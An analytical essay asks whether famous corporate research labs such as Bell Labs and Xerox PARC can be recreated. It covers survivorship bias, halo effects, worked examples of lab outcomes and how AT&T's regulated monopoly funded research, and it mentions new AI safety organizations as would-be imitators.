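# Can the Golden-Age Research Labs Be Copied? Survivorship Bias, Monopoly Rents and the Case of AI Safety Organizations

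## The famous labs and the argument against copying them

A corporate research laboratory is the part of a company that looks for new knowledge and technology. Large American firms ran many of them in the twentieth century, including well-regarded ones at General Electric, DuPont, Kodak and IBM. The two mentioned most often are Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T, and the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which belonged to the copier maker Xerox. These two and a few of their peers from roughly 1925 to 1985 are the golden-age labs, the ones people still remember for major discoveries.

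Quartz lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, the Trump administration, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos among those who want to recreate Bell Labs, and Episteme, a San Francisco research company backed by Altman, names Bell Labs and PARC as inspirations. History suggests this is "a tall task", according to *Bell Labs 2.0?* (Rogers, 2026). Some safety organizations, meaning bodies or teams inside AI companies whose main work is research on making AI systems safe, have similar plans. Resolution, a new nonprofit whose founders come from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, drawn from several branches of theory and experiment and led by research directors with wide autonomy. It hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million initially. How much to expect from such plans depends a good deal on why the old labs did so well.

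### Bell Labs and PARC

AT&T opened Bell Telephone Laboratories on January 1, 1925, in an industrial building in Greenwich Village, and most of the staff moved to a campus at Murray Hill, New Jersey, in the late 1940s. The lab employed about 15,000 people in the late 1960s and about 25,000 in the early 1980s, when its budget reached $2 billion a year, or roughly $7 billion in today's money. These figures come from *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (Gertner, 2026), a Wall Street Journal essay by the journalist who wrote the best-known history of the lab. The lab's staff invented the transistor and the silicon solar cell, worked out the first plans for a cellphone network, and wrote the Unix operating system and the C programming language. Claude Shannon, a mathematician there, founded information theory in 1948 by treating information as a quantity that engineers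 can measure in any medium. But the lab's Picturephone of the 1960s was clunky and too expensive, and its managers saw no value in the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet.

Xerox founded PARC in 1970. Its researchers built the first laser printer, Ethernet (the standard way of wiring office computers together), and the Alto, a personal computer with a graphical interface (pictures and a pointer in place of typed commands). *The rise and fall of the industrial R&D lab* (Works in Progress, 2020) recounts that Steve Jobs visited in 1979 and took many of the ideas into Apple's products, and that the PARC developer Charles Simonyi left for Microsoft, where he built the Office programs. Xerox had little success with the personal computer but did much better with the laser printer. Ben Reinhardt's *How can we enable more science fiction to become reality?* (2021) explains the difference by noting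 that Xerox could make and sell laser printers with the factories and salespeople it already had for copiers, but had neither for computers.

### Research, development and the telephone monopoly

Research is finding out something nobody knows yet, and development is turning existing knowledge into a reliable product that a factory can make at an acceptable price. The transistor, a tiny solid switch and amplifier that replaced the hot, fragile vacuum tube, took a great deal of both.

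In early 1946 the Bell Labs physicist William Shockley asked a new colleague, John Bardeen, why the group's attempts at a semiconductor amplifier had failed. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the surface of the material were blocking the electric field. Managers then encouraged Bardeen and Walter Brattain to study those electrons for their own sake, and in November 1947 the two stumbled on the effect that gave them a working transistor. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Riordan 2010) presents this as a case of basic research paying off almost at once because it had a practical mission around it. The first transistors used germanium, a rare metal, and Morris Tanenbaum did not get a silicon version to work until March 1955. He wrote in his notebook that it "should be a cinch to make." Bell Labs managers did not count the 1947 device as an innovation until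 it was widely used, first in hearing aids and later in military equipment and the telephone network.

Most of Bell Labs was development. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* reports that only about 1,300 of its roughly 24,000 staff worked in research in the late 1990s, and that research had always been a small part of the organization. People who talk of copying Bell Labs usually mean the research arm, about a twentieth of the whole, and it is unclear whether that arm could have done the same work without the rest.

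AT&T could afford all this because it was a regulated monopoly. The government let it supply telephone service without rivals and in return controlled its prices and profit. A monopoly rent is the extra profit a firm earns because something keeps its rivals out. Regulation caps that profit, but it can also let the firm include research in the costs its customers cover. A few cents of every dollar Americans spent on toll calls went to AT&T's research and development.

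The government challenged this arrangement in court, and two of its lawsuits against AT&T ended in consent decrees, which are settlements that a court makes binding without a full trial. In 1956 AT&T kept its monopoly but had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). In 1982 it agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and the breakup took effect in 1984. Bell Labs survived under a series of owners and now belongs to Nokia. *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (Physics Today, 2008) reported that only a handful of scientists there still did fundamental physics.

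### What the admirers say

Gertner's 2012 book, *The Idea Factory*, tells the history of Bell Labs mostly through its people. The 2026 essay is more direct about causes. The first is that the lab never ran out of good problems. Nobody had built a national telephone network before, so engineers had to work out how to get a call from New York to London, then how to carry a million such calls a day, then how to bill for them. Arno Penzias, one of the lab's Nobel laureates, called it "a problem-rich environment." Some problems were humble, such as how to sheathe an undersea cable so worms could not chew through it.

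Funding was steady enough that people could work on a problem for decades. Engineers at the lab sketched a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s. This patience had a drawback that admirers mention less often. In *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (2010), the historian Orville Butler, co-author of a history of AT&T's manufacturing arm, grants that AT&T paid for basic research. But he found that the monopoly often held back innovations to protect its returns on what it had already installed, so the public frequently waited for the results.

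Mervin Kelly, who rose from researcher to president of the lab, thought that new ideas came from friction between people with different training, so he put physicists, chemists, metallurgists and electrical engineers on the same team. At Murray Hill, he spread the departments out so that people had to walk past one another. Bardeen, a theorist, had an office in the laboratory of Brattain, an experimentalist, and the two were recording data side by side when they saw the transistor effect, according to *The Idea Factory*, Physics Today's review of Gertner's book.

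Gertner now thinks the most important feature of Bell Labs was that it had a factory and a customer. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, could build what the researchers invented, and the telephone network could use it. Even so, moving inventions from the lab to the factory was hard enough that Kelly stationed teams of lab engineers inside Western Electric plants. Fairchild Semiconductor, which sold the first commercial silicon microchips, had similar trouble getting results out of its lab. When Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild to found Intel, they put research and development directly into the production units. Their decision is awkward for admirers of Bell Labs, because they knew the problem first-hand and solved it by doing without a separate lab.

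Other admirers put freedom first, as in *Why Bell Labs Worked*, an essay from 1517, a venture fund that backs young researchers. One reader replied that the word "monopoly" does not appear in it. Accounts differ on how free the researchers were. Douglas Osheroff, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, recalled in an interview quoted in *Is legendary Bell Labs the US's "gold standard for innovation"?* (Corneliussen, 2013) that in the basic research area "we were allowed to research whatever we wanted." Riordan says that topics had to be ones that might help AT&T's products. Reinhardt suspects that both can be true, since managers who hire people already interested in the right things can leave them alone afterwards. Reinhardt calls this a hunch, but it fits the rest of the record, and it would make freedom partly a result of good hiring.

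Gertner also acknowledges the monopoly, calling it the most fortunate part of the lab's situation. The essay separates advantages of situation from advantages that managers made for themselves by seizing chances. A similar division runs through the whole debate, between the structure a founder can choose and the conditions a founder cannot. Structure covers a lab's size, its mix of disciplines, how long its funding lasts, how much freedom researchers have, how managers run it and how close it sits to those who apply the results. Conditions include the parent company's market position, government budgets, rival employers and the state of the science.

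Gertner's best evidence that management mattered is that AT&T chose to pay for early work on solid-state materials and for Shannon's mathematics, while other telephone companies around the world did no such work. Many of those companies were also monopolies, usually state ones, so a safe income cannot have been enough by itself, though it may still have been necessary. Another of Gertner's examples, Kelly's tour of the country during the Great Depression to hire Shockley and other young scientists, is harder to attribute to either management or money. Kelly had the good sense to do it, but he also had money when most universities and companies had none. In *The dream of bringing back Bell Labs*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith complains that Gertner's 2012 book tries to find a general theory of how groups innovate but never does. The complaint is fair, though one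 lab's history could hardly have supplied such a theory.

### The critics' argument

Critics of the copying project come at it from several directions. Put together, their case has five premises:

1. **Selection.** The labs that people study are a selected sample. Bell Labs has shelves of books about it, while labs that hired similar people, worked in similar ways and produced little have mostly dropped out of view. Drawing lessons only from the cases that lasted or became famous is survivorship bias.
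2. **Monopoly rents.** The labs in that sample lived on monopoly rents. AT&T had the telephone network and Xerox had the copier; General Electric and IBM had monopolies or something close to them in important products.
3. **Budgets and talent.** They also needed Cold War military budgets and a labour market in which few other employers could offer a scientist as much.
4. **Dependence.** The structure of these labs does not yield their results without those conditions.
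5. **Low odds.** A new organization that copies the structure should therefore expect a low success rate.

Few people assert all five. Ilan Gur, as head of the British research agency ARIA, argued that so many well-funded groups now compete for researchers and discoveries that no single lab could dominate as Bell Labs did. Gur would rather help scientists start companies, an approach discussed in an interview in Lawfare's *How to Solve America's R&D Bottlenecks*. Smith mostly agrees, citing work by the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues, who describe a new division of labour in which universities do the research, start-ups turn it into inventions, and large companies buy and develop the inventions. But Smith also suggests on Noahpinion that Congress could charter a national electricity monopoly, "Energy Bell", with capped profit margins and a legal duty to run a research lab. Smith calls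 the idea wacky and does not expect it to happen, but it implies that a legislature could create such a monopoly again, even if doing so would be unpopular.

According to The Browser's *Recreating Feet*, a 2024 essay by Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, argues that Bell Labs thrived under conditions that no longer exist, including discoveries from the Second World War and a monopoly that ran everything from the laboratory to the telephone line. Hackaday's *What Would It Take To Recreate Bell Labs?* starts from the same essay but is a little more hopeful. It says that nobody can bring the old lab back, but a company could still give researchers room to tinker. Osheroff thought it "almost impossible" to create a similar environment now, because companies have to show a profit.

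Reinhardt states the claim about conditions most precisely. Each great lab worked on a technology of obviously high potential, and its parent company had monopoly rents and needed the technology to fend off a threat to its existence. Without the threat, nobody in the company does the dull work of getting an invention into use. AT&T's threat was political, because the government would have had a reason to break up the company if telephone service had stopped improving. Reinhardt concludes that anyone who copies Bell Labs too faithfully today is bound to fail, but makes an exception for the AI labs of companies such as Google, which in 2021 had monopoly-like profits and a core business that better machine learning would directly improve.

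Others accept much of this history but still want to build such labs. In *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future*, Tsao (2025) says that giving up corporate research along with the monopolies would "throw away the baby with the bathwater," and wants government agencies and philanthropies to pay most of the cost of labs inside companies. In *Let's re-create Bell Labs*, published in Physics Today, the physicist Mark Raizen proposes a foundation that would support researchers for six years at a time.

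### Where the argument can break

The selection premise is about evidence and the monopoly-rents premise is about causes, so either can fail alone. If someone compiled a full list of twentieth-century corporate labs, failures included, and found that the ones with mixed teams and long funding had clearly done better, that would deal with survivorship bias but wouldn't show that a lab can get long funding without a monopoly behind it. If a foundation proved able to pay for twenty years of research, the monopoly would look dispensable, but it could still be true that most labs with that kind of support produce little and are forgotten.

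Survivorship bias also weakens the critics' own argument, though they seldom acknowledge this. If we cannot infer from the famous labs that mixed teams cause discoveries, because the sample omits undistinguished labs with mixed teams, then we cannot infer that monopoly rents cause discoveries either. The sample also omits the undistinguished labs of rich monopolies. Reinhardt's three conditions come from the same famous labs, and Reinhardt concedes a "streetlight effect" in relying so much on Bell Labs, which has more written about it. A critic who relies heavily on survivorship bias therefore needs other evidence about monopoly.

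Monopoly may also be a proxy for something more ordinary, such as funding that arrives every year regardless of the lab's recent results. Tsao's and Raizen's plans depend on this being true. But if Reinhardt is right about the threat to the parent, grants replace only part of what AT&T supplied, because a foundation can be as patient as a telephone monopoly but still lack a factory, a network, and an urgent need for the results.

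Critics usually cite Cold War budgets and the talent market together, but the two mattered at different times. Kelly was able to recruit Shockley in the 1930s, before the Cold War, because other jobs were scarce. In the 1970s, PARC hired many of its people from the Augmentation Research Center, which had pioneered the computer mouse with money from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Public spending had trained the staff whom a private lab then hired. A founder today could find generous public budgets and intense competition for researchers at the same time.

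The claim that the structure fails without the original conditions could mean that copying it achieves nothing, or only that the structure achieves less than it did for AT&T. Riordan notes that many companies set up central labs modeled on Bell Labs in the 1950s and 1960s, and that these also declined. Their decline is some evidence against the structure, but Bell Labs itself declined after it lost its funding, so the episode fits the weaker claim about as well as the stronger one.

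Even if the argument shows that the success rate is low, that does not settle what a founder should do. DARPA (called ARPA until 1972) succeeds with about 5 to 10% of its programs, by Reinhardt's figure, yet people hold it up as a model nearly as often as Bell Labs. It can tolerate that rate because it runs many programs and the few successes make up for the failures, whereas someone starting a single lab gets one try.

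## Survivorship bias in the history of research labs

Survivorship bias is the difference between the average achievement of all labs with a given structure, including the closed and forgotten ones, and the average for those that lasted or became famous. Readers of lab histories see only the second average. The two differ when a lab's results affect its chance of getting into the histories. Losing half the records of American corporate labs at random would leave historians with less evidence but would not bias the average. But companies close the labs that disappoint, and few people write books about those.

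Missing failures do not always invalidate a comparison. If labs with mixed teams and labs without them failed equally often and equally badly, the histories would overstate the success of both by about the same amount and could still rank them correctly. The ranking becomes unreliable when one structure fails more often than the other, because more of its failures are missing.

Survivorship bias affects the history of the golden-age labs at three levels. People remember some labs and forget others, which is what critics usually have in mind. They also remember some years of a lab better than others, and within those years they remember the projects that worked. Correcting for one of these biases doesn't correct for the other two. A historian who tracked down every corporate lab of 1950 could still describe each one by its best decade and its best inventions.

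Assessments of Bell Labs depend on which years are considered. *Memories* (Noll, 2015), a personal history by an engineer who worked there, concentrates on the "golden years" of the 1960s. Noll left for a White House job in 1971, came back two years later and felt that the lab had changed for the worse. During the government's antitrust case, he made a rough calculation that residential telephone customers were subsidizing business customers. His managers told him to leave Bell Labs as punishment, and he moved to AT&T. By 1980 the lab had more than 60 senior managers, and Noll thinks it may have become unmanageable. A founder who wants to copy Bell Labs therefore has to choose between the lab of 1965 and the much larger lab of 1981. Neither period was uniformly good or bad. The Picturephone, a very expensive failure, dates from the golden 1960s, and physicists at Murray Hill discovered the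 fractional quantum Hall effect, which later won a Nobel Prize, in 1982, well into what Noll regards as the decline.

### Why risky practices look good

In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell argued that managers learn by observing other organizations, but the ones they can observe are those that survived. He showed that a risky practice can therefore appear to improve performance even if it has no effect on performance across all organizations, including those that failed.

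Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015), in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, model each organization's performance as a random draw from a bell curve. An organization survives only if its draw is above some threshold. If two groups have the same average but one has a wider curve, that group has more disasters and more triumphs. Because the disasters close and drop out of the visible average, the group's survivors perform better on average than the other group's survivors.

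In symbols, let P be performance, c the threshold, μ the average and σ the standard deviation, which measures how wide the curve is. The average among survivors is then

E[P | P > c] = μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) / σ.

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at the point a, and Φ(a) is the share of the curve that lies below it. Suppose two groups of organizations both average 0, and organizations below −1 close. In the first group, with a standard deviation of 1, 84% survive, and the survivors average 0.29. In the second, with a standard deviation of 3, 63% survive, and the survivors average 1.80. Anyone who looked only at the survivors would think the second group's methods worked about six times as well, even though they made no difference to the average across all organizations.

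Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, according to Krakovsky (2004) in an article for Stanford's business school. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that anyone who wanted to fail spectacularly would need the same qualities. Much of what people admire in the golden-age labs could likewise lead to success or failure. Twenty years of funding with few questions asked gives a bad idea as much time as a good one. Denrell's 2003 analysis also predicts that concentrating resources, as a company does when it puts its research money into one central lab, will look better among survivors than spreading them out.

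The model assumes that practices differ in how widely their results vary. Business data provide some support for this. Denrell, Fang and Liu cite work by the organization theorist Daniel Levinthal, who found that firms differ in both underlying trend and variability, but mainly in variability. It is unclear whether research labs differ in the same way. The model also assumes that the risky practice is no better on average, in order to show that it would look better anyway. If long funding does help, then looking only at surviving labs exaggerates a real advantage.

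### A worked example with 1,000 labs

In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 labs have loose management and the other 500 have tight management. A breakthrough is worth 13.5 units, middling work is worth 1, and a lab that closes has produced nothing.

| | Loose (500 labs) | Tight (500 labs) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough, worth 13.5 | 25 labs (5%) | 5 labs (1%) |
| Middling work, worth 1 | 100 labs (20%) | 370 labs (74%) |
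| Closed, worth 0 | 375 labs (75%) | 125 labs (25%) |
| Average over all labs | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Average over surviving labs | 3.5 | 1.17 |

Each group produces 437.5 units in total, so the averages over all 500 labs are equal. But the loose group's total comes from only 125 survivors and the tight group's from 375, so the surviving loose labs look three times as productive. Looking only at survivors also exaggerates the loose labs' advantage in making breakthroughs. Among survivors, one loose lab in five has made a breakthrough, compared with one tight lab in 75, a ratio of 15 to 1. Among all labs, including those that closed, the ratio is 5 to 1.

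Someone who studies only the famous labs sees 30 breakthroughs, 25 of them in loose labs, so 83% of the labs that made a breakthrough were loose. A founder choosing a structure needs to know the probability that a loose lab will make a breakthrough, which is 5%. The two figures are easy to confuse when reading about Bell Labs.

Even the 83% means little unless we know how common loose labs were to begin with. If 833 of the 1,000 labs had been loose and management made no difference, loose labs would still account for about 83% of the breakthroughs. In Denrell, Fang and Liu's model of management fads, the firm with the best results probably uses whichever practice is most common, because more firms are trying it. Others then copy that firm, which makes the practice more common still. This kind of copying may partly explain the wave of central labs that American companies built after the war.

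Studying only failures would also mislead. Of the 500 labs that closed, 375 were loosely managed, so a historian who studied only closed labs would conclude that loose management ruins research.

The same table also supports the best reply to the critics. Loose labs produce breakthroughs five times as often as tight ones, so someone who values only breakthroughs should prefer the loose structure. The two averages are equal only if a breakthrough is worth 13.5 middling projects, the value of v at which 0.05v + 0.20 equals 0.01v + 0.74. If a breakthrough is worth more than that, loose labs also have the higher average. At 100 middling projects, which seems low for something like the transistor, loose labs average 5.2 and tight ones 1.74.

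The reply gets weaker if failed labs do harm, for instance by using up researchers' careers or publishing wrong results that others rely on. If each closed lab does damage worth d, the break-even value of a breakthrough rises to 13.5 + 12.5d. If a failure does as much damage as one middling project is worth, a breakthrough has to be worth 26 middling projects before the loose structure comes out ahead, which is still modest for a major discovery. The example therefore gives a founder no reason to avoid the loose structure, but it does give a reason to expect no breakthrough from the lab.

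Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March in which many firms compete for first place, each with its own average performance and its own spread around it. As the number of competitors grows, the average matters less to who wins, and in the limit only the spread matters. A funder who wants somebody to make the discovery and doesn't mind who would therefore do better to favor labs that take big risks. But the winner may be a mediocre organization that gambled, and mediocre organizations have the most reason to gamble, because they could not come first any other way.

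### The halo effect

All of this assumes that an observer can tell a loose lab from a tight one, but people often decide which it was after learning how it turned out. This is the halo effect, a term that dates to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. People infer specific qualities they have not observed from a general impression. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, applies the idea to business. Observers see a visionary leader and a vibrant culture in a profitable company, then see arrogance and complacency in the same people when profits fall.

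Rosenzweig's best evidence is a series of experiments by the psychologist Barry Staw. Groups worked on a task, and Staw then told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, though all had done about equally well. Members of the groups told they had done well remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change. This is a problem for anyone who relies on memoirs and interviews with retired scientists, since those scientists all knew whether their labs had succeeded.

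Survivorship bias comes from studying the wrong set of cases, and the halo effect is a separate error that distorts how cases are described, however they were chosen. Rosenzweig's history of business bestsellers shows that a study can correct the first error and still make the second. *In Search of Excellence* (1982) made both when it looked for what 43 outstanding companies had in common. *Built to Last* (1994) improved the sample by pairing 18 outstanding companies with 18 merely good ones from the same industries, but it took much of its information from press articles and company histories written by people who knew which companies had done best.

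Over the next five years, profitability fell at 30 of the 35 "excellent" companies with available figures and rose at the other five. It fell at 11 of the "visionary" companies and rose at five. Rosenzweig takes this as a sign that the books had described success without explaining it. This is weaker evidence than Staw's experiments, because companies chosen at their peak tend to do worse afterward whatever the reason for their success, and Rosenzweig does not estimate how much decline would have been normal.

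Opinions of how Bell Labs was run have also shifted with its parent company's fortunes. In the late 1990s its new parent, Lucent, was booming, and its shares had risen 430% since they first went on sale in April 1996. MIT Technology Review called the lab's old way of working an "Ivory Tower" that a monopoly could afford, and praised a new regime in which about half the researchers worked on joint projects with Lucent's business units. The boom ended a few years later, and the French company Alcatel took over Lucent in 2006. Admirers now mostly praise the old regime again. Gertner counts the lab's long horizons among its strengths, though they are much the same thing the magazine had criticized as an ivory tower.

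One protection is to rely on facts that a reputation can't easily distort, since it can distort descriptions such as "a culture of freedom" much more easily. Rosenzweig's examples, which are on the public record, are the turnover of top managers, the presence of large institutional shareholders and the extent of board ownership. For a lab, such facts would include headcount, the number of disciplines in a team, the length of appointments and who has to approve a project.

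In Noll's account of the research area at Bell Labs, a researcher who wanted to start something had only to convince a department head, with no long written proposal or outside review. But managers reviewed everyone's work each year, moved people who were not producing, and dropped topics that were not making progress, including a study of intelligence in pigeons. They also hired people whose dissertations already matched the lab's interests, and in Noll's view they knew how to make the freedom seem more complete than it was. Because this management was loose in some ways and strict in others, Bell Labs could go in either column of the table of 1,000 labs. That is awkward both for admirers who put freedom first and for critics who want to explain the lab away as a lucky example of loose management.

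### The misses inside the famous labs

Failed projects are harder to see than failed labs, because the lab's successes overshadow them. Noll estimates that the Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a screen, cost over $500 million to develop. The only consumer research behind it was a demonstration at the 1964 World's Fair in New York. Service opened in Chicago in 1971, and customers did not want it. Noll blames a belief inside the organization that Bell Labs knew best.

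The lab also worked for years on the millimeter waveguide, a hollow pipe that would have carried long-distance calls as very short radio waves. Managers cancelled it, and optical fiber eventually carried the calls instead. In the 1930s a Bell Labs engineer, Clarence Hickman, built a magnetic recorder that could answer a telephone and take a message. AT&T shelved it because executives feared that people would talk less freely on the telephone if they might be recorded. A generation later, the lab's managers dismissed the Arpanet, which relied on packet switching, a method that cuts a message into small pieces and sends each one separately. The federal government paid for the development of packet switching, which now carries most voice and data traffic.

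Xerox tried to sell what its PARC lab invented, although the lab's best-known miss is usually blamed on the company ignoring its inventors. In 1981 Xerox launched the Star, an office computer with windows, icons and a mouse, at more than $16,000 for a single workstation. It sold about 25,000 units and was too expensive and too strange for most offices.

Noll also mentions smaller embarrassments. When the new Philharmonic Hall in New York had terrible acoustics, a Bell Labs team took measurements and blamed the gaps between the ceiling panels, but closing the gaps made the sound worse. Larry Kersta, a Bell Labs researcher, built a business on "voiceprints", pictures of speech that were supposed to identify a criminal as reliably as a fingerprint. Voiceprints could not do this, and some of Kersta's colleagues testified in court against the technique.

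Different people were responsible for these failures, so it would be a mistake to add them up into a failure rate. The waveguide was a sensible bet, and stopping it was good management. Hickman's research succeeded, but the parent company refused to use it. The Picturephone was mostly a failure of development and marketing. A lab with no misses would probably be choosing problems that were too easy.

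The failures weaken some of the lessons that people draw from the successes. Patient funding supported the slow development of the cellular telephone, which admirers treat as proof that such funding works, but it also supported the Picturephone and the waveguide, which failed. The close link between lab and factory helped bring the transistor into use, but it also let AT&T suppress the recorder. Testing whether patient funding or an in-house manufacturer raises the odds of success would require a full list of the projects that had either, including the forgotten ones.

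Bell Labs' research productivity is also easy to overstate, because the usual list of the lab's triumphs draws on the whole organization, and research was a small part of it. MIT Technology Review puts research at about a twentieth of the staff. Noll puts it at about 6% of the staff through most of the lab's history and about 12% of the budget, a higher share partly because some research money went to development groups. Alfred MacRae, a former director at the lab who wrote the foreword to Noll's book, says 10%. MacRae credits the development areas with electronic switching, undersea cables, touch-tone dialing and the cellular system. A founder who credits the full list to a research staff of a thousand or so will greatly overestimate how productive research was.

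### Repeated success

Bell Labs kept succeeding, which gives its admirers a strong objection to explanations based on luck. Noll's list of Nobel Prizes for work connected with the lab includes discoveries from 1927, 1947–48, 1957, 1958, 1964, 1969 and 1982. The list is generous, as Noll's notes show. Many of the winners shared their prizes with people elsewhere, and some did part of the work at other institutions. For example, Charles Townes, who shared the prize for the maser and laser, was also at Columbia University. Still, these are major discoveries spread over 55 years, and the list omits information theory and Unix.

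Simple luck can't explain a lab making breakthroughs in five consecutive decades. Suppose a loosely managed lab has a 5% chance of a breakthrough in each decade, regardless of its earlier record. Its chance of a breakthrough in all five is about one in 3.2 million. Even with 500 such labs, the odds are more than 6,000 to 1 against any of them doing it.

But luck can accumulate from one decade to the next, and *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (Denrell, 2004) examines what happens when it does. If labs all start equal, and each decade they gain or lose a random amount of equipment, reputation and good staff that they carry into the next, about 25% of them will be ahead of the average in all five decades. Only 3% would be if each decade were a separate coin toss. The difference arises because a lab that gets ahead in the first decade falls behind only if its later losses exceed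 its lead. Denrell concludes that long-lasting differences in profit are not strong evidence that the firms differed to begin with.

Success can also lead more directly to further success. Once Bell Labs had the transistor, Noll's generation of engineers wanted to work there more than anywhere else, so the next discovery was more likely to happen there too. Liu and Tsay report a study of 8,297 acts on the American pop charts, in which acts that reached the top 20 did worse with their next single, on average, than acts that had peaked between 22 and 30. The biggest hits had depended more on growing word of mouth, which the musicians could not repeat. If research labs work at all like this, a founder might learn more from a lab that was steadily good than from the most famous one.

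Incomplete records can make success look more repeatable than it is. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown and colleagues, 1992) examined claims that mutual funds with good past performance continue to do well. Volatile funds that lose heavily tend to disappear from the data, so the volatile funds that remain are ones that did well in both the earlier and later periods. Past success then seems to predict future success even if no manager has any skill.

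These models only partly answer the admirers. Staying above average for five decades is a much smaller achievement than Bell Labs's, and the studies concern profits and fund returns, which may not behave like scientific discoveries. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, compared American companies' records from 1965 to 2008 with a random process in which a firm's next position depends only on its present one. More firms stayed near the top than the process could produce, which is evidence that luck does not explain everything. But lucky firms with long winning records were common enough to fool many observers. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, conclude that one has to estimate how much past success contributes to later success before inferring ability from a long record.

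The size of Bell Labs alone explains some of its repeated discoveries. In 1965 its research area had about 840 people, 6% of a staff of 14,000. Suppose each had a one-in-5,000 chance of making a Nobel-class discovery in a given year. The lab would then make one about every six years, or nine in 55 years, which is close to the actual record. With the same odds per person, a lab of 60 people, roughly the size Resolution hopes to reach, would take 83 years on average to make its first. The one-in-5,000 figure is only a guess fitted to the record, and a small lab might well have better odds per person. But a lab with many people can be expected to make repeated discoveries even if each person is very unlikely to make one.

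Bell Labs seems to have had some lasting advantage, but its record cannot show which one, because nearly everything that might have mattered lasted as well. The telephone monopoly paid for research throughout, and the network kept supplying hard problems. Most of those who joined stayed for their whole careers, and when William Baker took over research in 1955, he mostly continued what his predecessor, Ralph Bown, had started. Fifty-five years at one lab, with the same parent company and many of the same people, is much closer to one case than to five independent ones. Separating the causes requires cases where some were present without the others, such as foreign telephone monopolies with safe incomes and no comparable research, or later imitators like Interval Research that had the structure without the telephone company.

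Money and structure may also have worked together, because a loose lab gains more than a tight one from a parent that can afford to keep it open after a failure. In the example of 1,000 labs, three-quarters of the loose ones closed after a single draw. Over five draws, a loose lab's chance of at least one breakthrough rises from 5% to 23%, while a tight lab's rises only from 1% to 5%. AT&T could afford to be patient for as long as telephone customers were paying.

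## Monopoly rents as a source of research money

If competition would leave a copier maker with an 8% return on its capital, but its patents let it earn 20%, the extra 12 percentage points are monopoly rent. Its managers can pay that money out as dividends, spend it on research or waste it. Xerox paid for PARC out of these rents. AT&T funded Bell Labs differently, though in most accounts that money was monopoly rent too. Regulators capped AT&T's profits, and customers paid for the research as one of the costs of telephone service, which were deducted before profit was calculated.

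### The fee behind Bell Labs

In the 1970s AT&T had 23 operating companies, which together served at least part of every state except Alaska and Hawaii. Each paid AT&T a fee under a "license contract" and in return received advice, head-office services and a continuous program of research. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979) describes the arrangement in detail, because the commission had to decide how much of the fee Pacific Telephone, about 90% owned by AT&T, could pass on to Californians.

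The contract had existed in much the same form since 1918. Until October 1974 the fee was 1% of an operating company's revenue, after some adjustments. Pacific paid $12.2 million in 1965, and its share of Bell Labs' research bill that year was $6.5 million. So about half a cent of each dollar of Pacific's revenue went to Bell Labs through the fee.

That is less than the few pennies of each toll-call dollar that Riordan mentions, but Riordan was also counting development at Western Electric. The fee paid only for what the Bell System called research and fundamental development. Western Electric paid Bell Labs separately to design specific products. When the commission's staff examined the lab's projects, they found 85 charged to the fee and about 200 to Western Electric.

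Because the fee was a fixed percentage of telephone revenue, the money grew with that revenue regardless of what the lab had recently produced. But AT&T could not raise the fee by spending more. If research and head-office costs came to more than 1% of revenue, the company had to find the difference elsewhere.

In October 1974 AT&T began billing its actual costs instead, plus a return on the capital it used to provide the services. Pacific's fee rose 57% the next year, from $29.6 million to $46.7 million, which suggests that the old 1% fee had fallen well short of the costs. Only $2.3 million of the increase was for Bell Labs, whose part of the whole fee fell to about 40%. The popular picture of Bell Labs passing all its costs directly on to telephone customers therefore fits the lab's last decade under the old AT&T better than the 1960s.

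Few outsiders looked closely at this arrangement. The commission believed that its investigation was the first complete one, though the contract was about 60 years old and other states had reduced the fee for various reasons. Two of its accountants worked on the question full-time for about two years. One of them, Lloyd Humphrey, objected that the operating companies paid the fee but did not have the final say over how AT&T spent it, though a scientist at Murray Hill might have welcomed that.

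### What an extra dollar of research did to profit

Regulators set telephone prices so that a company could expect to collect a certain total:

allowed revenue = operating expenses + depreciation + (permitted return × capital)

Operating expenses are the year's running costs, such as wages and the license fee. Depreciation is the part of the cost of long-lived equipment that the company writes off that year. Capital is the value of the equipment it has not yet written off. The permitted return has to cover both interest on the company's debts and its shareholders' profit. Pacific's permitted return rose from 5.5% to 6.75% over the 1940s and 1950s, according to a reference article from EBSCO.

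The table shows what happens when a company spends one more dollar on research or, alternatively, on equipment that lasts 20 years. The company starts with $1,000 of capital, a permitted return of 6%, expenses of $300 and depreciation of $50. The table leaves out income tax.

| | Before | $1 more on research | $1 more on research, regulator allows half | $1 more on equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
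| Operating expenses | $300.00 | $301.00 | $301.00 | $300.00 |
| Depreciation | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.05 |
| Customers' bills | $410.00 | $411.00 | $410.50 | $410.11 |
| Left for investors | $60.00 | $60.00 | $59.50 | $60.06 |

Regulators let AT&T earn a percentage only on capital, and Pacific recorded the license fee as an operating expense. If the regulator approved a dollar of research spending, customers would therefore pay one dollar more and investors would get exactly what they got before. This contradicts the common claim that AT&T had a reason to spend lavishly on research because it earned a percentage on its costs.

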